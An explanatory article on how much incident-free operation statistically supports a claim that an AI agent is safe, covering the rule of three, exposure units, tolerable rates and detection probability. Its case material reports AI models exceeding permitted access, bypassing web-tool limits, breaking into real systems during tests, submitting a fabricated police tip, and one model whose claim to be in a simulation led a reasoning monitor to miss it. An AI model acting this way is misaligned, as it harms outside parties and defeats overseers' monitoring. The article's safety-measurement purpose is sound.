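# How much incident-free operation it takes to show that an AI system is safe

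## What an incident-free record can and cannot measure

An incident-free record is a period of operation in which nobody detected a serious failure. Companies that run AI systems offer such records as evidence of safety. In July 2026, Tesla told investors that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without human supervision and without a "notable" incident, as Compton reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (2026). How much safety such a record demonstrates is a statistical question that predates AI.

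Surgeons faced this problem decades ago. In 1983, Hanley and Lippman-Hand published "If nothing goes wrong, is everything alright?" Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, put the same question to surgeons who were claiming zero deaths in their series of keyhole operations. They collected well-known published series of appendix and gall bladder removals, none of which reported an injury to a major blood vessel that cost a patient a limb or their life. But the series were small, and the highest risk of such an injury consistent with their results ranged from 0.4% for one series to 12% for another.

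### Thirty thousand clean tasks

Suppose an organisation uses a software agent, an AI program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, such as editing files, running code and sending messages. The agent has completed 30,000 tasks, and nobody has detected a serious incident. The organisation will accept at most one serious incident per 100,000 tasks. Does the agent meet that limit?

A record of 30,000 tasks without an incident can't settle whether an agent's incident rate is tolerable. An agent that caused incidents at exactly the tolerable rate would cause an average of 0.3 in that many tasks, and 74% of the time it would cause none. An agent with ten times that rate would cause an average of three, but it would still cause none 5% of the time.

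| True incident rate | Average number of incidents in 30,000 tasks | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 30 | less than one in a trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.6 | 55% |
| 1 in 100,000 (tolerable) | 0.3 | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 97% |

The incident-free record is very strong evidence against an incident rate of 1 in 1,000 and fairly strong evidence against 1 in 10,000. It is nearly useless around the tolerable rate, where the organisation has to make its decision. An agent twice as dangerous as allowed has a 55% chance of a clean record, and an agent ten times safer than required has a 97% chance, so one clean record does little to distinguish the two.

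### The model behind the percentages

The *incident rate* is the expected number of incidents per unit of *exposure*, which is the amount of operation in which an incident could have happened. The unit is a task for the agent and a mile for a robotaxi. Calendar time is a poor substitute for exposure because the amount of operation per month can change quickly. Tesla's unsupervised total rose from 380,000 miles in July 2026 to almost two million in October, according to MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026), so the fleet gained about four times as much exposure in those three months as in all the time before.

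The true incident rate per task, *r*, is unknown. Each task passes without an incident with probability 1 − *r*, so all *n* tasks pass with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*. When *r* is small, this is almost exactly e^(−*rn*), where e ≈ 2.718. For *r* = 0.00001 and *n* = 30,000, the exponent is −0.3 and the probability is 0.74. This is the zero-incident case of the *Poisson model*, the standard description of rare events, in which the chance of seeing exactly *k* incidents when the average is *m* equals e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!.

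The model assumes that incidents are independent, meaning that one incident makes the next neither more nor less likely, and that their rate stays constant over the whole record. Either assumption can fail for an agent. A faulty tool could spoil two hundred tasks in one afternoon, and an update to the agent's underlying model could change the rate overnight. Research on testing AI systems before release makes similar assumptions. For example, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) has a developer test the system repeatedly on independent inputs, with a fixed distribution representing the conditions of real use. Both assumptions are taken as true here and tested in later sections.

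The calculation also assumes that someone would have noticed any incident. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for judging robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, lists four reasons why an unsafe system may have a record without harm: limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting, and chance. The Poisson model accounts for chance and, through *n*, for limited use, but not for cautious operators or incomplete reporting. Incidents may also become public only months after they happen. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which the company disclosed on 9 October. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) also lists hacking attempts on a Canadian government site in May and June, which the evaluator Transluce attributes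 to AI agents and reported only on 28 September. A count based on public reports in August would have missed both.

### Standard error and upper bound

The simplest estimate of the agent's incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the number of tasks, which is zero. The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that chance alone produces. If the agent's true rate were exactly the tolerable one, 1 per 100,000 tasks, the number of incidents in 30,000 tasks would have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of √0.3, or about 0.55. Dividing by 30,000 gives a standard error of about 1.8 incidents per 100,000 tasks, nearly twice the rate the organisation wants to measure.

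That calculation used the true rate, which nobody knows in practice, so people use the estimated rate instead. The usual standard error for a proportion *θ* measured on *N* trials is √(*θ*(1 − *θ*)/*N*). With a clean record, the estimate of *θ* is zero, so the standard error is zero too, as if the measurement were perfect. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show this happening on a real benchmark of 20 questions about tool use. They criticize the formula only for small benchmarks and consider it fine for tests with thousands of examples. But the approximation behind it needs a fair number of incidents as well as a large number of tasks, so it fails even for 30,000 tasks if none had an incident.

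A better approach is to ask how high the true incident rate could be before a clean record became surprising, which by convention means having a chance of 5% or less. For 30,000 clean tasks, the answer is 1 in 10,000, because an agent with that rate has a 5% chance of a clean record. This is the 95% *upper bound*, the highest rate that the record does not rule out at that level of confidence. A shortcut called the rule of three gives it as 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of tasks or miles in the record. For Tesla's 380,000 miles, the upper bound is about one notable incident per 127,000 miles, provided that "notable" had a fixed meaning before anyone looked at the record.

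The upper bound of one failure in 10,000 tasks is about the highest rate that fits the agent's record reasonably well, not a forecast of how often it will fail. Eypasch and colleagues make the same point about surgery, where a small incident-free series has a higher bound than a large one, but this does not make the operation more dangerous. The agent may fail far less often than the bound, but the bound is still ten times the tolerable rate. Showing that the agent meets the tolerable rate would take more incident-free operation or another kind of evidence.

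### Testing a claim of safety

An organisation deciding whether to deploy an AI agent needs a decision rule. Statisticians describe how such a rule can go wrong in terms of a *null hypothesis*, a claim that stands unless the data count strongly enough against it. In much research, the null hypothesis is that a treatment has no effect, but *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) points out that it can also be that a quantity lies on one side of a given value. For a safety decision, the cautious null hypothesis is that the incident rate is at or above the tolerable rate, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy the agent.

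A *false positive* is a dangerous agent that passes the test, and a *false negative* is a safe enough agent that fails it. The *significance level* is the highest false positive rate the organisation will accept, usually 5%, and the organisation has to set it before looking at the data. *Power* is the probability that a safe enough agent passes.

If the organisation accepts any agent with 30,000 clean tasks, an agent exactly at the limit, which the null hypothesis counts as not good enough, passes 74% of the time instead of the 5% the organisation wanted. The rule can't be made stricter on the same data without rejecting every agent, because a count of incidents can't go below zero. Holding false positives to 5% with 30,000 tasks would therefore leave the test with no power.

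Getting false positives down to 5% takes about 300,000 tasks without an incident, but this requirement also produces many false negatives, rejecting agents that are safer than required. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which works out how many test cases an AI system needs, sets limits on both kinds of error in advance and considers a system whose true failure probability is about half the permitted one. An agent that safe, with one incident per 200,000 tasks, would complete 300,000 tasks without an incident only 22% of the time. An agent ten times safer than required would do so 74% of the time.

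### What the 95% refers to

At 95% confidence, at least 95% of upper bounds computed the same way will lie above the true rate, as long as the assumptions hold. An upper bound of 1 in 10,000 therefore doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the agent's true rate is below 1 in 10,000, though most people would read it that way. Greenland and colleagues point out that the true value is either inside a single interval or outside it, and we can't use the 95% to tell which.

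Suppose a careless developer builds 1,000 agents, each with a true rate of one incident per 5,000 tasks, and runs each for 30,000 tasks. The agents cause six incidents each on average, but two or three will have clean records by luck. The method gives each of those an upper bound of 1 in 10,000, which is wrong because the true rate is twice that. The method still meets its 95% confidence level, because only about 17 of the 1,000 bounds fall below the true rate (those for agents with one incident or none), and 95% confidence allows 50. That confidence level applies to all 1,000 agents together, so a reader who sees only the clean records would be wrong to think each of their bounds has a 95% chance of being right.

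If a careful developer's agents all failed once in a million tasks, the bound on every clean record would be correct. The arithmetic for any one clean record is the same for both developers, but they produce different sorts of agents. To get from a record to a probability that a particular agent is safe, one has to add a belief, drawn from other evidence or assumptions, about the sort of agents its developer produces. Statisticians call this belief a prior.

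Professional training doesn't protect people from this confusion. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how students, researchers and clinicians read statistical results. In one of them, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six statements about a 95% confidence interval, all of which were scored as false. About 2% got all six right, and experience made practically no difference. One statement was that we can be "95% confident" that the true value lies in the interval. Hanley worded his rule for clean records in nearly the same way. Other researchers have criticised the questionnaire's method, and the phrase is probably harmless among people who know what it means, but it will mislead readers of a press release.

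### Proof of safety, or no evidence at all

One way to misread a short clean record is to take it as proof that the system is safe. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) gives the example of a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. A calculation had called for 1,800 patients, but the investigators enrolled only 100. That left them a 5% chance of a statistically significant result even if the treatments differed by the amount they considered important. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

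The agent's 30,000 tasks are a somewhat better search than that, though not a good one. If the agent were twice as dangerous as the organisation allows, the chance of seeing at least one incident would have been 45%. Someone who assumes the agent is safe until an incident shows otherwise would usually still believe that after all 30,000 tasks. Publishing the bound next to the zero seems to help. Among Australian students in research that Lytsy and colleagues reviewed, 39% took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when they saw it as a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval.

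It is also a mistake to dismiss an incident-free record because it falls short of proof. Altman and Bland describe a similar mistake in medicine, involving 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after heart attacks. Only five of the trials reached statistical significance, but all 24 together showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Doctors were slow to appreciate the treatment because most of the individual trials looked like failures. Clean records can be combined in the same way if the system and its use stay the same, so ten stretches of 30,000 clean tasks provide as much evidence as one of 300,000. Even one stretch of 30,000 is some evidence, since an agent with the tolerable incident rate is about 15 times as likely to complete it without an incident as an agent with ten times that rate.

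*Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hospital that is short of beds with heart monitoring and starts putting low-risk patients in ordinary beds. After six months and 100 patients, nobody has had a cardiac arrest or come to other harm. The risk is evidently low, but 100 patients are far too few to show that it is zero; the upper bound is about 3%. Whether that is low enough depends on how much risk the hospital is prepared to accept.

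Failing to find something is evidence that it is absent if the search was large enough. Martin Burton writes on the Evidently Cochrane blog that reviewers of medical trials fairly often see no detectable difference across enough patients to conclude that any remaining effect is too small to matter and further studies are unnecessary. The search size needed depends on the size of effect, or the rate, that somebody cares about. For an organisation that could tolerate one incident per 1,000 tasks, this agent's record would have been long enough well before task 30,000.

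## Defining the incident, the exposure and the tolerable rate

The software agent's upper bound of 1 in 10,000 comes from two numbers, zero incidents and 30,000 tasks. Both depend on decisions about what to count. The organisation should make those decisions before it looks at the logs, because once an awkward event has turned up, it is easy to think of a reason to exclude it. The organisation also needs to know how likely anyone was to notice an incident, since a system that nobody watches will have no recorded incidents even if some occurred.

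### What counts as an incident

An organisation can define incidents by harm, by fault or by involvement. Under a harm definition, an event counts if somebody lost money, data or health because of it. Under a fault definition, it counts if the AI system did something wrong. Under an involvement definition, it counts if it is of a stated kind and the system took part in it, regardless of fault or outcome.

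Whether incidents are counted by harm or by involvement makes a large difference to the cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. The report describes things that Claude models did on real websites during the company's tests and internal work, and Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* goes through them. One model hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the server and used it to run its own commands. Another submitted a real government form when it should have used a practice copy. Others obtained public data that normally costs a fee, or used link-shortening services to get around limits on Anthropic's web tools. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had "minimal real-world impact", so a count by harm would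 be close to zero, while a count by involvement would include all of them.

The false tip to the Philadelphia police is harder to classify. Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was about an unsolved murder. It wrote in the tip form that it had seen someone matching the description near the street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. The tip ended up as spam and never reached investigators, so it would not count as an incident under a definition based on harm. The model's instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to the passage quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone.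 Reviewers might disagree about whether to blame the model for inventing a witness or whoever wrote the instructions.

A drawback of defining incidents by harm is that luck and other people's safeguards affect what gets counted. If the tip had not gone to spam, the same behaviour might have sent detectives after a suspect who didn't exist.

A definition that counts only incidents that were the model's fault depends on somebody's judgement, often the developer's. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The company described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, after rerunning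 parts of the sessions with altered evidence, Anthropic withdrew that description and attributed the models' behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. That change in judgement alone would have raised the count of incidents that were the model's fault from zero to three.

Involvement is the easiest of the three for an outsider to check, which is why crash researchers often count all crashes serious enough for a police report. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) includes a similar count. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, and in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations. Counting those runs doesn't require judging how badly the model behaved. But an involvement definition can be too broad to be useful for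 judging safety. *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, treats it as a failure whenever a system performs its intended function less well than it should. By that standard, the software agent has probably failed many times in 30,000 tasks, mostly by doing mediocre work.

For the agent, a workable definition of an incident would be any action that the user had not authorised, that affected something outside the task's workspace, and that the organisation could not undo. A reviewer can check the logs for such actions, which would include the false tip, without waiting for harm or assigning blame.

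The organisation also has to decide what counts as one incident. Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents but seven runs, because Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs. In another of the four incidents, 15 outside systems installed a malicious software package that Claude Mythos 5 had published. UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip* relays a New York Times report, based on anonymous sources, that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, which could count as one incident or 20. The Poisson model assumes independent incidents, so it makes sense to count events with a shared cause once and separately record the number of people affected. The counting rule doesn't change the bound for a clean record, but it matters once an incident occurs.

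### Choosing a unit of exposure

A good unit of exposure carries roughly the same risk each time. Otherwise, the incident rate depends on which units are counted, as in Anthropic's search for break-ins. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, or session logs, of cybersecurity tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of all sorts, and an automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Dividing the incidents by each total gives very different rates.

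| Exposure counted | Transcripts | Break-ins found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything searched | 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |
| Signs of internet access | 9.2 million | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| Cybersecurity tests in the first scan | 141,000 | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |

The highest rate is about 2,500 times the lowest, and the arithmetic is correct in every row. But a model without internet access can't break into a company's server, so most of the 481 million transcripts contain no exposure to this kind of incident. The bottom row is the most informative about cybersecurity tests, but it would be a poor guide to ordinary use, in which nobody asks the model to attack anything.

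The software agent's record has the same weakness. The organisation has 30,000 incident-free tasks and needs about 300,000 to support its tolerable rate. It could make up the difference by having the agent rename 270,000 files. The rule of three would then give a bound of 1 in 100,000, but the organisation would have learned nothing about tasks in which the agent sends messages or edits live data. If the agent could have done serious damage in only 3,000 of the original 30,000 tasks, the bound for tasks of that kind is 1 in 1,000. The overall bound of 1 in 10,000 still applies to future work with the same mix of tasks, but not to a department that uses the agent only for the risky ones.

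Tasks also differ in length. The runs in which Anthropic's models broke into other systems each took between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, while a typical office task might take a few minutes. When lengths vary that much, agent-hours are usually a better unit, because a longer run gives the agent more chances to go wrong. Reliability engineers often use time in this way when they quote a mean time between failures. If the agent's tasks take six minutes on average, the tolerable rate is one incident per 10,000 hours, and the agent has a record of 3,000 hours. Hours are misleading if the agent spends most of them waiting for other programs to finish. For a chatbot that only answers questions, conversations are a natural unit. For a narrow kind of incident, the best unit is the number of opportunities for it to occur, such as the number of live web forms the agent opened.

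A rate looks smaller when it is measured over a smaller unit of exposure. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of what Anthropic reported about its model Claude Mythos Preview, puts attempts to circumvent restrictions at less than 0.01% of completions. A completion is normally a single response from the model, and an agent may need 200 of them to finish a task. At 0.01% per completion, about 2% of such tasks would include an attempt. Readers who want a per-task rate have to do this conversion themselves, and they can't if a company publishes no exposure figures.

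### Deriving a tolerable rate

Whether one serious incident per 100,000 tasks is a strict limit depends on how much people will use the agent. At ten million tasks a year, that rate means 100 serious incidents a year, or about two a week.

An organisation can better set the tolerable rate by deciding how many incidents a year it could accept and dividing that by the number of tasks it expects in a year. If it could accept one incident a year across ten million tasks, the tolerable rate is 1 in 10 million, and the agent's upper bound of 1 in 10,000 is 1,000 times too high.

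The tolerable rate also depends on whose use we count. Suppose the ten million tasks come from 500 customers who each run 20,000 a year. At 1 in 100,000, each customer would have an incident about once in five years and might accept that, but the vendor and the public would still face 100 incidents a year. A regulator should therefore usually want a lower rate than any single customer would. The calculation should use expected rather than current volume, because if volume grows fivefold, the incident rate must fall to a fifth to keep the number of incidents the same.

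Another way to set the tolerable rate is to compare costs with benefits. If an incident costs $50,000 to put right and each task saves $2, the agent breaks even at one incident per 25,000 tasks. An organisation willing to lose a quarter of the savings to incidents would tolerate one in 100,000. This works when the same people get the savings and bear the costs, but not when an incident harms someone like a murder victim's relative, who gains nothing from an AI company's web tests.

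Incidents of different severity need separate rates. Anthropic considers its October cases significantly less severe than the break-ins, and an organisation might reasonably tolerate a thousand wrongly submitted forms for every break-in. Almost all the incidents counted in a combined rate would then be wrongly submitted forms.

### Allowing for incidents that nobody noticed

Let *c* be the probability that somebody notices an incident when one happens. If the true incident rate is *r*, noticed incidents occur at a rate of *c* × *r*. A clean record means that nobody noticed an incident, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/*n* on *c* × *r*, and therefore 3/(*cn*) on *r*. If people miss half of all incidents, the agent's bound worsens from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. If they miss 90%, it worsens to 1 in 1,000.

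The record is equivalent to an amount *cn* of fully watched operation. When monitoring varies, we can calculate *cn* for each part of the record and add the results. If the agent did 10,000 tasks with a 90% chance of detection and 20,000 with a 15% chance, the record is equivalent to 9,000 + 3,000 = 12,000 fully watched tasks, and the bound is 1 in 4,000.

Unmonitored operation adds almost no evidence that a system is safe. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes about 133 million exchanges between Claude models and roughly 50,000 people on Anthropic's human feedback platforms. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging of suspicious traffic. A lack of recorded misuse in those exchanges would be very weak evidence that none occurred, unless someone went back and read the transcripts.

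### A clean period that wasn't

Anthropic's 2026 disclosures show how much an incident record can change after the period it covers. The earliest of the three break-ins disclosed in July dated from April, but Anthropic began its transcript review only on 23 July. The first scan missed some transcripts of tests with internet access. The company found these in August while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and discovered a fourth break-in, from January. The table shows how many incidents from the company's own tests between January and 22 July were known on each of four dates.

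| Date of the count | Known break-ins | Known false police tips |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | 0 | 0 |
| 30 July | 3 | 0 |
| 9 September | 4 | 0 |
| 9 October | 4 | 1 |

The numbers may rise because Anthropic is still reviewing transcripts, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable", but they hadn't noticed the tip either. They found it in the website's records after Anthropic contacted them, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

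Delays like this make the latest part of any record unreliable. Suppose the software agent did its 30,000 tasks over 100 days, at 300 a day, and incidents take 72 days to come to light. By day 100, only incidents from the first 28 days, or 8,400 tasks, would be known, so the upper bound is about 1 in 2,800.

Careful evaluators also rely on short incident-free records. In its review, METR (2026) agreed overall with Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks "without major incidents". At the time, nobody had found the January break-in, which involved an early version of the same model. The break-in happened in a test and METR's statement was about public use, so the statement may well be correct. But how strongly those weeks support the argument depends on how likely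 it is that someone would have noticed a major incident.

### Estimating the chance of detection

The most direct way to estimate *c* is to plant test incidents. Suppose someone slips 20 realistic fakes into the logs without telling the reviewers, and they catch 16. The estimate of *c* is 80%, but because the sample is small, the 95% lower bound is about 60%. Using 60% gives an upper bound of 1 in 6,000 on the agent's incident rate. That figure combines two 95% bounds, either of which could be wrong, so we can only guarantee at least 90% confidence in it.

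Anthropic similarly replayed known incidents through its monitors. The filters that block dangerous actions in its coding product's automatic mode would have stopped two of the three main break-ins. Other monitors, which read a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 case, the one that worried the company most. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. The company's newest tools blocked all the cases in the October report. But such results probably overstate *c*, because the known incidents are the ones that somebody managed to find, and engineers who build a detector after studying an incident will make sure it catches that incident. The samples are also tiny, so even a monitor that catches three out of three incidents could have a true detection rate as low as 37%.

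Auditing a random sample of logs avoids the need for fakes, but it provides little information about rare incidents. If a reviewer reads 1,000 of the agent's tasks closely and finds nothing, the audit alone gives an upper bound of 3 in 1,000 on the incident rate. Audits are more useful for milder, more common events. If the reviewer finds 12 minor unauthorised actions and routine monitoring had flagged three of them, *c* for such actions is about 25%. Serious incidents may be easier to notice, since people complain when a database disappears, but the false tip produced no complaint.

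AI reviewers make much larger audits possible. In Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, Claude read the 9.2 million that a filter had picked out. Claude may share blind spots with the models it was checking, and it could not find incidents in the transcripts that the filter had discarded. Reading a random sample of those 472 million would help to estimate how many incidents the filter missed.

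A third method, *capture-recapture*, comes from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, researchers mark one catch, release it, and see what share of a second catch carries the mark. With AI incidents, two independent detectors replace the two catches. Suppose users report six minor incidents and a log scan finds eight, with four on both lists. The scan found four of the users' six, so it catches about two thirds of incidents. Since it found eight, the total is about 12. The two lists together contain ten different incidents, so both detectors missed about two, and the combined *c* is about 83%.

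With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. If only three incidents had been on both lists, the estimated total would have been 16. The method doesn't work on a record with no incidents, so the organisation has to use milder events here too. The method also assumes that an incident missed by one detector is no more likely to be missed by the other. But both detectors tend to miss quiet incidents, as Anthropic and the police both missed the false tip for ten weeks. This makes the overlap between the lists misleadingly large and the estimated total too low, so the organisation should treat the resulting *c* as optimistic.

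## Calculating how much incident-free operation is needed

Once an organisation has defined an incident, chosen a unit of exposure and set a tolerable incident rate, it can calculate how much incident-free operation would support the claim that a system's rate is no higher than that. It also needs to know how likely a safe system is to complete that much operation without an incident, since even a very safe system can have one.

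### Deriving the rule of three

Let *p* be the tolerable incident rate, written as a probability per task. As before, an agent with exactly that rate has a clean record after *n* tasks with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The organisation wants *n* to be so large that such an agent would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides and dividing gives

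*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

The numerator is −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. For a tolerable rate of 1 in 100,000, the exact formula gives 299,572 tasks and 3/*p* gives 300,000.

An organisation that already has *n* clean tasks can solve the same equation for *p*, which gives an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the incident rate. This is known as the rule of three. The three is the average number of incidents that an agent with a true rate equal to the bound would cause in *n* tasks. When the average is three, the chance of seeing none is e^(−3), or about 5%. An organisation therefore always needs enough clean exposure that an agent at the limit would have caused three incidents on average.

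Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 paper made the rule known to doctors, but *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example of a dye that radiologists inject to make scans clearer. The standard dye causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new dye has been given to 167 patients without a reaction, so the upper bound on its risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, 12 times the known risk of the old dye. Lowering that bound to the old dye's risk would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction.

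The shortcut gives figures that are too high for small samples. Eypasch and colleagues recommend it for more than 30 patients, though it is still close at 20, where it gives 15% and the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), gives 14%. At three patients, the shortcut gives a useless 100%, while the exact formula gives 63%.

People sometimes use the bound as if it were an estimate. According to the drug safety guide, regulators tell companies to use the rule of three when they assign a frequency to a side effect discovered only after a drug went on sale. Companies would then list a 1% risk for a side effect that none of 300 trial patients had. The guide acknowledges that this can make some side effects look more common than they are.

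### Exposure for a given rate and confidence

To use a different confidence level, the organisation replaces 0.05 in the formula with 1 minus that level. The factor of 3 becomes 4.6 at 99% confidence and 0.69 at 50%. The last column of the table assumes that the agent does 300 tasks a day.

| Tolerable rate | Clean tasks for 50% confidence | For 95% | For 99% | Time needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
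| 1 in 1,000 | 690 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 10 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 100 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 2.7 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 690,000 | 3 million | 4.6 million | 27 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 6.9 million | 30 million | 46 million | 270 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 69 million | 300 million | 460 million | 2,700 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 690 million | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 27,000 years |

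Raising the confidence level requires less extra exposure than lowering the tolerable rate. Going from 95% to 99% confidence takes about 50% more exposure, while cutting the tolerable rate to a tenth takes ten times as much.

The software agent needs another 270,000 clean tasks, or two and a half years at its present pace, to support the claim that its incident rate is tolerable. If the organisation can count on noticing only 60% of incidents, the total rises from 300,000 tasks to 500,000. A hundred copies of the agent could finish the remaining 270,000 tasks in nine days if there were enough real work for them. But if incidents take 72 days to be discovered, as the false police tip did, the organisation would still have to wait that long before it could call the record clean.

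The same calculation applies to tests run before release. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to eight sets of test prompts that developers use to support safety claims about AI models. Seven of the eight contain at least 299 prompts, enough to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 100 if the model gives no harmful answers. None has the 2,995 needed to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. A model that gives harmful answers to 1 in 1,000 prompts would have a 73% chance of giving none on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts.

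Kaur also points out that test prompts are often paraphrases of each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent prompts would. An agent's tasks can have the same problem. Suppose they come in batches of 25 similar jobs, and when one job fails, each of the others has about a 10% chance of failing with it. Each failure then comes with 2.4 others on average. The standard correction, which Kaur treats as a rough approximation, divides the number of tasks by 3.4. The agent's record is then equivalent to about 8,800 independent tasks, which gives a bound of 1 in 2,900. An organisation that counts all the failures in a batch as one incident can keep its bound of 1 in 10,000, but each incident may then affect several tasks.

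Averaging the bounds for separate types of task also gives an overall bound that is too high. If the organisation splits the 30,000 tasks into ten types of 3,000, the bound for each type is 1 in 1,000, and so is the average. The bound for all 30,000 tasks together is still 1 in 10,000. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* warns that combining several such bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. To get a bound on the total, the organisation should pool the tasks first and apply the rule once.

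### When the record contains an incident

The rule of three applies only when there have been no incidents, but the same reasoning also works when there have been some. After *k* incidents, the organisation finds the average number of incidents, *m*, for which the chance of seeing *k* or fewer would be 5%. For one incident, the Poisson model gives e^(−*m*) × (1 + *m*) = 0.05, so *m* = 4.74 and the bound is 4.74/*n* instead of 3/*n*.

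| Incidents | Multiplier | Upper bound after 30,000 tasks | Tasks needed for a bound of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 1 in 6,300 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 1 in 4,800 | 630,000 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 1 in 3,900 | 775,000 |

One incident in the first 30,000 tasks would raise the bound by 58% and add 174,000 tasks to the total needed, but it would not disqualify the agent.

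The organisation should decide in advance how many incidents it will allow. Suppose it plans to accept the agent after 300,000 tasks without an incident, but one happens and it extends the test to 474,000 tasks. Each row of the table is correct for a single test of that length, but the extension gives the agent a second chance to pass. An agent whose incident rate is exactly the tolerable rate has a 5% chance of passing the original test, and the extension raises its total chance to 7.6%. Further extensions after a second and a third incident raise it to almost 11%. Restarting the count from zero after an incident creates a similar problem.

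*CORE-RL* (2026), which presents a method for testing control programs that learn by trial and error, correctly calculates that about 45 clean runs are enough to show a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence. It then suggests adding runs for as long as certification still looks feasible. But its bounds hold only if the tester fixed the number of runs beforehand, so a tester who follows this advice will accept bad programs more often than the 10% of the time that 90% confidence allows.

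Testers can check a zero-incident test while it runs without weakening its result, because the agent passes only if it completes 300,000 tasks without an incident. More flexible tests can use statistical bounds that stay valid however often testers check the results and whenever they stop. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* develops such a bound for the chance that the next task produces a kind of failure nobody has seen before. This chance differs from the incident rate because it falls as testers discover more kinds of failure.

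### How often a good agent passes

An agent that is safe enough can easily fail a test that allows no incidents in 300,000 tasks. An agent must be about 13 times safer than required to have an 80% chance of passing, and about 58 times safer to have a 95% chance.

A longer test that allows some incidents improves those odds. An agent with exactly the tolerable incident rate has a 5% chance of passing each test in this table.

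| Test | Chance of passing at half the tolerable rate | At a tenth of the tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|
| No incidents in 300,000 tasks | 22% | 74% |
| At most 1 in 474,000 | 31% | 92% |
| At most 2 in 630,000 | 39% | 97% |
| At most 3 in 775,000 | 46% | 99% |
| At most 12 in 1.94 million | 82% | over 99% |

The best number of incidents to allow depends on how safe the organisation thinks the agent is. If it expects the agent to be ten times safer than required, allowing one incident is worthwhile because it cuts the chance of wrongly rejecting the agent from 26% to 8%, with 58% more tasks. If it expects the agent to be only twice as safe as required, it needs almost two million tasks for a reasonable chance of passing it. That would take about 18 years at 300 tasks a day, and the agent would cause about ten serious incidents in that time.

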